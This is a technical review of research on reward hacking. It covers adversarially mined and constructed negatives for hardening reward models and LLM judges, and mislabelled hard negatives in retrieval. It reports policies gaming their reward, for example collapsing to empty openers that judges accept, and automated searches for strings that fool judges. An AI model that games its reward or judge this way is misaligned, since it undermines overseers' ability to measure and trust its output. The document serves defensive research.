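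Adv-RM therefore mainly helps when developers can't tell exactly when to stop training, which is usually the case. A reward model that tolerates three times as much training reduces the harm from stopping at the wrong point. A developer who could measure true quality at every step would stop ordinary training when quality peaked and gain little from Adv-RM. Two language-model judges and a reward model graded these policies on 128 prompts, with no human graders. One of the judges, Llama 405B, had missed most of the attacks on one reward model.

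Retraining did not make the reward model less accurate on ordinary comparisons. Its RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain on the hard chat questions and a small loss on the easy ones. (Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so it is not an independent test.)

In the synthetic experiment, about 1,000 mined pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. This seems plausible, because an attacker that has learned to omit punctuation gets more reward by doing it again than by looking for a second weakness. A third round of attack and retraining also brought little further improvement.

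Adv-RM with two rounds takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Ordinary training took 224 A100 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy, while Adv-RM took 672. Each round adds 224 hours because it requires training a new attacker (192 hours) and a new reward model (32 hours).

### Errors that both reward models share

The second reward model can expose only errors that it does not make itself. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a bad response if all the reward models rate it highly. The attacker's reward makes this worse, because an attacker that came across such a response would learn to avoid it. In the table of made-up scores, the exploit that both models overrate earns −36, less than the response that both rate poorly.

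Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share many errors. If longer responses usually won in that data, the models will probably overrate length, whatever order they saw the examples in. Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model using a second reward model from a different developer, NVIDIA, which may leave fewer shared errors. In their attacks on the two Nemotron models, both reward models came from NVIDIA. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other, which suggests that different reward models make different errors. The Nemotron result is weaker evidence of this, because the attack on the larger model used the 70-billion-parameter one as r₂, so the attacker had trained specifically on responses that the smaller model scored low.

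The end of the second round is ambiguous for the same reason. An attack may stop working because the reward model no longer overrates bad responses, or because the two models share the remaining errors. Training stayed stable for longer, which shows that at least some damaging errors were gone, and the modest response lengths are evidence against the worry about length.

It is also unclear why the method works. The attacker found gibberish and missing punctuation, while the over-optimized policy drifted into heavy formatting, yet correcting the errors the attacker found delayed the policy's failure. The added pairs may teach the reward model something general about strange text, but the experiments do not distinguish this from other explanations.

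### How REFORM steers a policy toward errors

REFORM does without a second reward model and without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang take a preference dataset, swap the chosen and rejected response in every pair, and train a policy π⁻ on the result. This policy should write the kind of response that people reject. They then use the reward model to guide what it writes. At each position they take the five tokens that π⁻ considers most likely and select the token v that maximizes

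r(x, [y₍<i₎, v]) + α · log π⁻(v | x, y₍<i₎),

where y₍<i₎ is the response so far and α sets how much weight fluency gets. The first term pulls toward a high score, and the second keeps the text close to what π⁻ would write. The reward model has to score unfinished responses here, although it learned from complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because scoring every possible continuation would be impossible, and earlier work had found the shortcut good enough in practice.

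The published code is looser than the formula. It turns the policy's preferences and the reward model's scores into two sets of probabilities, adds them, and samples from the result. Suppose π⁻ gives one of five tokens a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the other four, and the reward model scores all five equally. At the code's default temperature of 0.6, the 90% token is sampled only about a third of the time. This may explain why many of the published examples contain misspellings and odd capital letters.

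Pathmanathan and Huang search for false negatives as well as false positives. They steer a well-trained policy toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates, then add these to the data as chosen responses.

They search only from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margin. One would expect the opposite choice in hard-negative mining, but they chose these pairs because of an earlier finding that low-loss examples have the most influence on what a reward model learns. From each pair they generate one new response of each kind and keep it if it reverses the ranking, which for a supposedly bad response means outscoring the original chosen one.

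The reported dataset sizes show no sign that this filter removed anything. The Anthropic Helpful-Harmless dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and the PKU BeaverTails dataset, which also concerns safety, grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10%, or two new pairs for each of the selected 5%. The search did not always succeed on test prompts, so the filter would probably have removed some pairs, and the reported totals may be the sizes before filtering.

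### A policy trained on flipped preferences can write good answers

A rejected response is worse than the alternative but can still be good. In the train example, someone may prefer Response A, which shows its working, to B, which gives only the answer, even though B is also correct. Flipping this pair trains the policy to write B. If the reward model then steers the policy toward higher scores, the policy may well add correct working, because that scores well. This good response would then outscore the original chosen one, pass the filter, and enter the training data as a negative. The filter cannot catch this mistake because it uses only the scores of the reward model it is meant to correct.

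The risk is smaller in the safety datasets that Pathmanathan and Huang used, where the rejected response often gives harmful help that the chosen one refuses to give. They asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether the new responses to test prompts were about as harmful as the originals. They did not run this check on the responses they added for retraining, citing the cost of labelling, and they recommend human review as an improvement.

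Even in safety data, the labels can train a reward model toward the wrong preference. In one of REFORM's published examples, the prompt is about stealing personal data, and both the chosen and the rejected response explain how to do it. REFORM's new response gives similar advice with many misspellings, and the reward model scores it 6.0, against 3.4 for the chosen response. Training on the new response paired with the chosen one teaches the reward model to prefer criminal advice that is spelled correctly. This corrects a real error, but it still treats a harmful response as the better one.

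REFORM was also less reliable at finding false positives, the errors that matter most for defending against reward hacking, than at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. The simplest baseline, random rewording by a language model, found false positives about as well as REFORM did and failed mainly on the underrated responses. Pathmanathan and Huang could find more false positives by considering ten tokens at each position instead of five, but the text became less readable, and they did not want to train on meaningless responses.

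### What REFORM's tests measured

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model change test responses by making them wordier or by capitalizing, repeating, or misspelling harmful words. They counted how many pairs the reward model ranked correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. Retrained reward models did better on average, though slightly worse on capitalization. In the version published at the ACL conference, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. REFORM also did better than RRM while adding far fewer pairs, since RRM expanded the datasets eightfold.

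However, as they define the measure, the changes apply to the chosen response, so the tests measure how often the reward model wrongly lowers the score of a good response after a superficial change. A policy in training exploits the opposite error, in which the reward model wrongly raises the score of a bad response. The tests don't measure that error, so the improvement of 35% to 45% is little evidence about reward hacking.

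Retraining slightly lowered accuracy on unchanged test pairs, from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs each, these are losses of about three and nine pairs, well within sampling error. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the losses this small only by training a new reward model on all the data. When they trained the existing BeaverTails reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3%. REFORM therefore requires complete retraining, as Adv-RM does.

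The 2025 version also reports results for policies trained against the retrained reward models. They were slightly less harmful according to Gemini and about as readable, with small and mixed changes in diversity. None of these tests optimized strongly against the reward model. Best-of-n sampling used 16 responses, a KL divergence of only 1.8, and the reinforcement-learning runs stopped early. Since over-optimization appears only when optimization goes far enough, these experiments can't show whether REFORM delays it.

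### Testing against attacks that the defense did not train on

Adv-RM and REFORM both leave open how well a retrained reward model resists a different attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their reward model against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues ran such tests on their own reward models, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. An automated search made up to 512 small edits to a rejected response, stopping once it outscored the chosen one. The edits were simple typos and word changes, token swaps chosen with access to the reward model's internals, or plausible word swaps suggested by another language model.

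The defense was to edit training responses in similar ways and penalize the reward model whenever an edited response outscored its original. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of edits in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 edits.

| Training of the reward model | Typos and word changes | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
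| Against typos and word changes | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Against token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Against several attacks together | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Each defense helped most against the attack it had trained on or a similar one. Plausible word swaps, which none of these defenses had trained on, still succeeded at least 96% of the time, though they needed more edits. Bukharin and colleagues' attack might likewise have failed after two rounds while other attacks still worked.

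Even partial robustness helped in policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against reward models defended against several attacks together, and the policy drifted less from its starting point than with an ordinary reward model. At the weaker of two KL penalties, a judge preferred its responses 46.3% of the time and those of the ordinarily trained policy 42.6%, with the rest tied, a small but statistically significant difference. A more strongly defended reward model had a higher loss on ordinary comparisons than the undefended one but still produced the better policy. The slight loss of accuracy under REFORM is therefore not a strong argument against it.

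### Training the attacker and the scorer together

The closest thing to a replication of Adv-RM is in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* by Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025). They rebuilt Adv-RM for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Their version used two process reward models trained from different random seeds, and they compared it with their own method, APRM. In each case the process reward model guided a separate language model through mathematics problems by judging its steps. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over five benchmarks. These are plain averages of the individual scores, because several of the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

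| Guidance | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote over five answers) | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Adv-RM, adapted to steps | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ReST-MCTS, trained on data from a tree search | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| APRM | 83.3% | 81.8% |

Adv-RM helped a little with one model and more with the other, but it did far worse than the alternatives. This is only weak evidence against the original method, because Juneja and colleagues changed the task, the data and the type of reward model, and measured correct answers under guidance instead of how long a policy could train before quality fell. The result does suggest that Adv-RM's recipe may not work in other settings without adjustment.

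In APRM, an attacker takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. The attacker earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The two take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the reward model's training data is correct steps. The other half comes from current and earlier versions of the attacker, so that the reward model does not forget how to detect earlier attacks.

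A program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution, using algebra, numerical evaluation, units and similar checks. Because the labels do not depend on a second reward model, the program can detect an error that two reward models share. But it needs a reference solution, which exists for mathematics exercises but not for most of what people ask a language model. The program may also mark a correct step as wrong because the step takes a different route from the reference.

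APRM beats ReST-MCTS by an average of about 2.3 points across four language models, less than the 3.4 points that Juneja and colleagues report. Adding APRM's scores to a reward for correct final answers when training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its MATH-500 score from 80.0% to 86.8%. The reward model still kept accepting steps that applied a theorem outside the conditions where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their attacker was too weak to generate such mistakes. Consistent with this, enlarging the attacker improved results more than enlarging the reward model did.

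*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is part of a wider move away from fixed reward models. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several methods that update the reward model alongside the policy, because an improving policy soon writes responses unlike those a fixed model was trained on. One of them, GAD, trains a scorer to tell a stronger teacher model's responses from the policy's own. GAD treats every policy response as a negative, so it doesn't need to search for false positives, but it also doesn't check whether those responses are bad. Early in training, most of them are probably worse than the teacher's. As the policy catches up, more of the negatives are good responses, and if the policy ever matched the teacher exactly, the labels would carry no information about quality.

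## Negatives that are wrong by construction

Adv-RM and REFORM search for high-scoring responses, and someone or something then has to work out which of them are bad. Other methods start from the label. Engineers build a response in a way that should make it wrong, then train the scorer to reject it. Here are three ways to do this for the train question, with invented examples:

| Construction | Example | Why it is wrong |
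|---|---|---|
| Borrow a response to another prompt | A recipe for lentil soup | It is off topic |
| Keep only the first sentence of a solution | An announcement that the two times need adding | It contains no answer |
| Alter a correct solution | Working that treats 95 minutes as 1 hour 25, then 16:05 | The final answer is wrong |

The altered solution looks most like Response C, the confident wrong answer that the reward model overrates, but it is also the hardest negative to build reliably.

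### Responses to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, took negatives from elsewhere in the preference dataset. They assume that a preference label can be caused by how well a response serves the prompt or by an artifact, a feature unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. In ordinary preference data both responses are on topic, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, picking the longer response gives 80% accuracy. If an artifact always accompanies quality, no amount of such data can show whether people preferred the artifact or the quality.

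Responses borrowed from other prompts separate the two causes. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues added two response pairs from elsewhere in the dataset, which gives six responses and 14 new comparisons. In eight of these, a response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one. In the other six, both responses are borrowed and are labeled a tie.

Suppose 60% of chosen responses use bold text, compared with 40% of rejected ones. In the eight off-topic comparisons, the prompt's own chosen and rejected responses each win four times, and the borrowed responses they beat are also half chosen and half rejected. Bold text therefore appears in 50% of winners and 50% of losers. With the original comparison included, the figures are about 51% and 49%, so bold text no longer helps much in predicting which response wins. The method's main attraction is that the same arithmetic applies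 to artifacts nobody has noticed.

Most borrowed responses are easy to reject. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new comparisons and kept the roughly one third where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This is hard-negative mining with the labels fixed in advance. The added comparisons enlarged the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million.

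The labels still depend on the assumption that even the rejected response to a prompt is acceptable. This can be false. If a prompt asks for help with a crime and the rejected response provides it, a refusal borrowed from another prompt would be better, but the rule labels the refusal as worse.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came from hard chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. A reward model also can't learn from an off-topic response how to spot a wrong step in a solution.

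RRM held up better than the ordinary reward model when used to select among more responses. Liu and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling on AlpacaEval 2, where a language-model judge compares responses with GPT-4's and a correction removes the advantage of length. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised the win rate from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. However, much of RRM's benefit may come from correcting for length. A policy trained with DPO had a win rate of 33.5% when it used the ordinary reward model's labels and 52.5% when it used RRM's, but ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%.

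### Making a good answer worse

Later work builds negatives that stay on topic. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to be worse on one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. It also improves weak answers in the same way, with the original serving as the rejected response. Crome keeps a version of RRM's idea by placing two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie.

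They trained all three kinds of reward model on the same preference data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Reward model | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM are in safety and reasoning, where an answer's content matters more than its relevance. Those gains are for reward models that read two responses together and pick one. For reward models that score each response separately, Crome led RRM by only 2 points on the same base model and did worse on hard chat questions.

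Crome also beat RRM in best-of-n sampling. With 32 samples per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the response Crome picked 45.5% of the time and RRM's pick 22.0%, with the rest tied. Best-of-32 is still mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5.

On-topic rewrites bring back some of the labelling problem, because a rewrite may not make the answer worse. Srivastava and colleagues verify the pairs for this reason, then keep those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Any mislabelled pairs that remain are likely to pass this filter, as with REFORM's.

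### Responses with no content

Judges that compare a response with a reference answer can fail more crudely, by accepting responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word opener with no working or answer, and the judge accepted about 90% of all the responses.

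Other judges had the same problem. Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty responses, which were generic openers, punctuation or a blank space, on five sets of questions. On average, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time.

To build negatives, they sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judging examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. That sentence usually restates the task, but for a very easy question it might already contain the answer, so a few of these labels could be mistaken. They added the 20,000 negatives to the original examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set to produce Master-RM.

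| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst case | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, with the 20,000 negatives added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Here it compares each judge with the majority vote of five of the paper's authors on 500 responses. A judge that had only learned to reject more often would agree with people less, but Master-RM's agreement drops very little.

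None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so the judge did not just memorize them. They still closely resemble the training negatives, since both mostly start a solution without solving anything. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the constructed negatives removed most of what was left. They helped most clearly on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

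Zhao and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no training. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their answer with the reference. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. A judge also often needs to see the question on such tasks to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

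### Phrases that the builder did not think of

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested Master-RM and nine other judges on phrases found by automated search. The search covered text to which a language model assigns high probability, and kept short strings that changed a judge's rejection to an acceptance. A policy could plausibly write such text during training. In the main test, a string replaces the whole response, and a question counts as a failure if the judge accepts any one of the strings, of which there are often several hundred. This measures the worst case rather than how often a policy would succeed.

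Six general-purpose judges failed on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Master-RM did far better, but so did the same kind of judge without the constructed negatives:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned judge without the negatives | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Multi-subject questions | 2.5% | 2.3% |

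Training on the 20,000 first sentences therefore protected Master-RM against empty openers but added almost no protection against other strings. Neither judge accepted any response when Li and colleagues attached the strings to an ordinary wrong solution, so the remaining weakness of these two judges is that they can accept a response containing only such a string.

### Variety and number

Li and colleagues then used the strings they had found as negative examples. They fine-tuned three judges on 10,000 examples each, half of them correct answers. The incorrect half included bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. To test whether the training generalized, they trained each judge on strings found with models from its own family, such as Llama, and tested it on strings found with other families.

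The choice of strings mattered greatly for Omni-Judge, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Li and colleagues sorted the 265 strings in its training pool into nine types by surface features, and two of those types made up 230 of the strings. Training on a naive sample from this pool left the false positive rate on unseen strings at 32%, compared with 30% before training. Sampling each type equally often from the same pool reduced the rate to 10%. On the strings used in training, the rate fell from 99% to almost zero with both sampling methods, so testing only on those strings would not have revealed the difference.

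Li and colleagues also varied the number of different strings:

| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | False positives on unseen strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 5, each from a different type | 1.3% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% |
| 20, spread across the types | 12.5% |
| 50, spread as far as the pool allowed | 99.9% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 98.2% |
| All 265, with each type equally frequent | 10.0% |

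With five strings, the judge also began rejecting 16.5% of correct answers, while the other trained versions accepted all of them. Ten strings covering every type worked better than the full pool. At 50 strings, the rare types had run out and 41 of the strings came from two types. The judge trained on those 50 accepted nearly everything. So did the judge trained on the ten most effective strings, which are the ones a simple form of mining would pick. Training on badly chosen negatives therefore left Omni-Judge far easier to fool than no training did.

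Each row is a single training run, so the exact figures might not replicate. The pattern did not extend to the other two judges. Both were built on Qwen models and had more balanced pools. Naive sampling cut false positives for one of them, Qwen3-30B, from 98.3% to 0.4%. For the other, the number of strings made no noticeable difference.

Omni-Judge might not have needed retraining either, because cleaning its input might have worked as well. Much of its weakness involved special formatting markers. When Li and colleagues left out every string with a marker or a similar giveaway, its false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, well below the 10% that balanced training achieved. For Qwen3-30B, the same exclusion lowered the rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also triggered false positives.

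A search with a different random seed produced 3,954 new strings. The balanced Omni-Judge failed on 12% of questions against these strings, and the naively trained one failed on 31%. The two hardened Qwen judges failed on 9% and 10%, up from about 0.5%. Part of that rise may reflect the larger number of strings, since one successful string is enough for a judge to fail a question.

### Training a policy against a hardened judge

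All of these tests use fixed strings. To see whether a policy would find a weakness by itself, Li and colleagues also trained policies against Qwen3-30B with and without hardening. The policy was a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and each run produced 8,000 responses. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of those responses.

| Dataset and judge | Collapsed runs | Median false positives per run | Correct responses |
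|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original judge | 5 of 10 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH, hardened judge | 0 of 10 | 40 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, original judge | 3 of 10 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K, hardened judge | 0 of 10 | 17 | 12.8% |

Empty responses accounted for 88% of the original judge's false positives. Across the 20 runs with each judge, hardening cut these from 11,594 to 74. Li and colleagues had built their negatives from other kinds of string, so here the training generalized to an exploit that the policy found for itself. Two policies on MATH and one on GSM8K still ended up writing very short responses, even though the hardened judge rejected most of the bad ones.

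These runs used a judge hardened with naive sampling, so the result supports hardening but doesn't show that variety helps. Li and colleagues tried to test variety in training too, using Omni-Judge. But the policy never found that judge's weakness, even without a defense, so the comparison could not show a difference.

Hacking persisted in two other setups, neither of which used a hardened judge. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the original Qwen3-30B produced 96 to 191 false positives in each of three runs. With a different judge, general-verifier, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all responses were false positives.

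General-verifier had looked like the safest of the ten judges on the fixed strings, failing on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. The policy exploited something else. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then accepted it, much as Zhao and colleagues suspect large judges do. (They had also found this verifier accepting a single blank space on 67% of MATH questions, so its good result with Li and colleagues may partly depend on how each team ran the test.)

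As Gupta and Joshi point out, the evidence that hardening works during training comes from a single pairing of policy and judge, and nobody has reported training a policy against Master-RM. A stronger policy might be able to exploit the hardened Qwen3-30B judge.

### Plausible errors

A person would reject nearly all of these negatives at a glance, whether they are off topic, empty or stray strings. Capable policies also make mistakes that are much harder to see. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier working without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

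*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) constructs wrong solutions that look right. For each mathematics question, the policy writes 16 solutions, and a rule-based checker picks one with the correct answer. An assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker still accepts the result. The correct and altered solutions form a preference pair, and the reward model trains on these pairs at every step of policy training.

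The table gives the average share of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The Qwen policy trained against the fixed reward model collapsed around step 120, when its average reward jumped to nearly the maximum. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The altered solutions did not copy whatever exploit caused the collapse, so the reward model must have learned something broader from them, from the fresh correct solutions, or from both. Hong and colleagues did not separate these effects. Cooper also needs a rule-based checker to build its pairs, and it beat that checker by only half a point, so where a reliable checker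 exists, using it directly to reward the policy works almost as well.

The checker's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but 28% of those it rejected were correct too. It rejected most of these because it could not parse an unusual answer format. If the assistant fails to introduce an error and also changes the answer format, a correct solution can enter training as a negative. This is probably rare, since the assistant has instructions to get the answer wrong.

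Tasks outside mathematics often have no answer to check. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) constructs near misses for a benchmark that tests reward models on the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools. It starts from the highest-scoring records of completed tasks and makes small edits to the agent's text while leaving the tool calls unchanged. In the edited version, the agent might recommend a weaker option or follow a condition that the user has since dropped. The same method could supply training negatives.

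These methods can only produce mistakes that someone has thought of or that an assistant model can write. A tool that only changes numbers in a correct solution would never produce Response C, which dismisses the right answer as a common mistake. Smaller edits also make it less certain that the result is worse. A soup recipe is clearly a wrong answer to a question about train times, but an agent's slightly weaker recommendation may suit the user just as well, so the response still has to be checked.

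## Mislabelled negatives in retrieval and contrastive learning

Researchers who train text retrievers have been dealing with mislabelled negatives since at least 2020. Their datasets label very few of the passages that answer a question. MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search queries, has 8.8 million passages and labels an average of 1.1 of them as relevant to each question, because annotators looked at only a few candidates. Training then treats every other passage as irrelevant. *CA-HNM* (2026) points out that a passage without a relevance label may still be relevant.

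The assumption that an unmarked passage is irrelevant is nearly always right for a random passage, but it fails at the top of the ranking, where hard negatives come from. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) examined one test question with much more complete labels than the training data, in which a question has at most four marked passages. Of the 50 passages that a retriever ranked highest for the test question, 45 were relevant. If those 45 were the only relevant passages in the collection, a random negative would be mislabelled about once in 200,000 draws, and a negative drawn from the top 50 would be mislabelled nine times in ten.

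As a retriever improves, it ranks more of the relevant passages at the top, so more of its hardest negatives are mislabelled. A reward model has the same problem, because the more accurate it is, the more of its highest-scoring responses are good.

### How often mined negatives are relevant

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, manually checked the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were relevant. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge top-ranked negatives. The model rated 38.8% as relevant for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 47% for questions from Stack Exchange. The rate was generally higher in larger collections, which contain more passages that could answer a question.

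*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check training sets that other researchers had already mined. In MS MARCO, where each question came with 25 hard negatives, 67% of questions had at least one that was mislabelled. (The paper's text says 56%, but its table gives 326,301 questions out of 485,823.) Most affected questions had only one or two, so roughly 3% to 5% of all the negatives were mislabelled. These sets were far cleaner than the top-ranked passages that Qu and colleagues checked.

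How often negatives are mislabelled also depends on the queries. In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, only 3% of queries had a mislabelled negative. MS MARCO has many vague queries, such as "name meaning yin and yang", which dozens of passages answer equally well. Open-ended prompts in preference data also have many good responses.

Preparing the data can add more mislabelled negatives. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish retriever, used document titles as queries and split each document into passages. A second passage from the same document then ranked near the top for that title, although only the first counted as relevant.

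### What contamination does to a retriever

Qu and colleagues trained retrievers on MS MARCO with three sets of negatives. They gave each question 1 point if the highest-ranked relevant passage came first, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on down to tenth place. The table shows the average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100.

| Negatives | Mean reciprocal rank |
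|---|---|
| Random | 33.3 |
| Hard, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| Hard, after removing likely mislabelled ones | 36.4 |

Unfiltered hard negatives were worse than none, but in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, one hard negative per question helped a lot. They had searched for passages that lacked the answer, which is easy to check when the answer is a name or a date. Qu and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for questions with longer answers.

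The harm also seems to depend on the contamination rate. In Moreira and colleagues' experiments, where the rate was closer to 40%, unfiltered hard negatives still did slightly better than random ones (54.1 against 52.5 on a different measure of ranking quality). The datasets and models differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), a survey of 35 papers, concludes that contamination can lower performance by 10% to 15% in difficult domains. However, its MS MARCO figure compares two different retrieval systems, so Qu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence.

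### Filtering with a stronger model

Qu and colleagues used two kinds of model to remove mislabelled negatives. A *dual encoder* turns questions and passages into lists of numbers separately, which makes it fast enough to search millions of passages. A *cross-encoder* reads the question and the passage together, which is more accurate but too slow for a full search. They combined them in four steps:

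1. Train a dual encoder with random negatives.
2. Train a cross-encoder on the labelled positives and on negatives sampled from the dual encoder's top 1,000 passages.
3. Score the dual encoder's top passages with the cross-encoder, and keep as negatives only those that score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Retrain the dual encoder with these negatives.

For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second-ranked unlabelled passage explained the conversion. The filter removed it and kept a passage about processor speeds, ranked fourteenth. A manual check found that more than 90% of the labels assigned this way were correct. The cross-encoder itself learned from unchecked negatives in step 2, but sampling them from 1,000 passages instead of the top few probably excluded most of the mislabelled ones.

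Moreira and colleagues replaced the fixed cutoff with one that depends on the labelled positive's score. Their best rule discards every candidate that scores at least 95% as high as the positive. If the positive for a question scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76. If the positive for another question scores 0.60, the cutoff is 0.57. For that second question, a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would keep a candidate that scores 0.69, well above the known right answer.

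They compared five rules using nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. BEIR is a standard collection of retrieval tests.

| Candidates discarded | Three question-answering sets, small model | 15 BEIR sets, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 51.44 |
| The ten highest-ranked | 56.95 | 54.66 |
| Those scoring above 0.7 | 57.59 | 55.81 |
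| Those less than 0.05 below the positive, or above it | 58.35 | 59.77 |
| Those scoring at least 95% of the positive | 58.56 | 60.55 |

Moreira and colleagues chose the best setting for each rule on the three sets in the first column, so the small differences there mean little. The second column is more convincing because they kept the same settings for a larger model and many more tests. The 95% rule remains in use, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies it to retrieval from images of pages.

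According to the Llama judge, the filters reduced mislabelled negatives by 57% on Natural Questions and 50% on Stack Exchange, leaving contamination rates of about 17% and 24%. Stricter cutoffs did not help, because they also removed useful hard negatives.

All these filters assume the scoring model can be trusted. Thakur and colleagues tested this by having six cross-encoders rank each question's hard negatives and checking whether the ones GPT-4o had flagged ranked highest. On two of the four datasets, the best cross-encoder found only 53% and 64% of the flagged negatives. Thakur and colleagues suspect the cross-encoders had trained on the same contaminated data. Adv-RM has a similar weakness, since its second reward model cannot expose an error it shares with the first.

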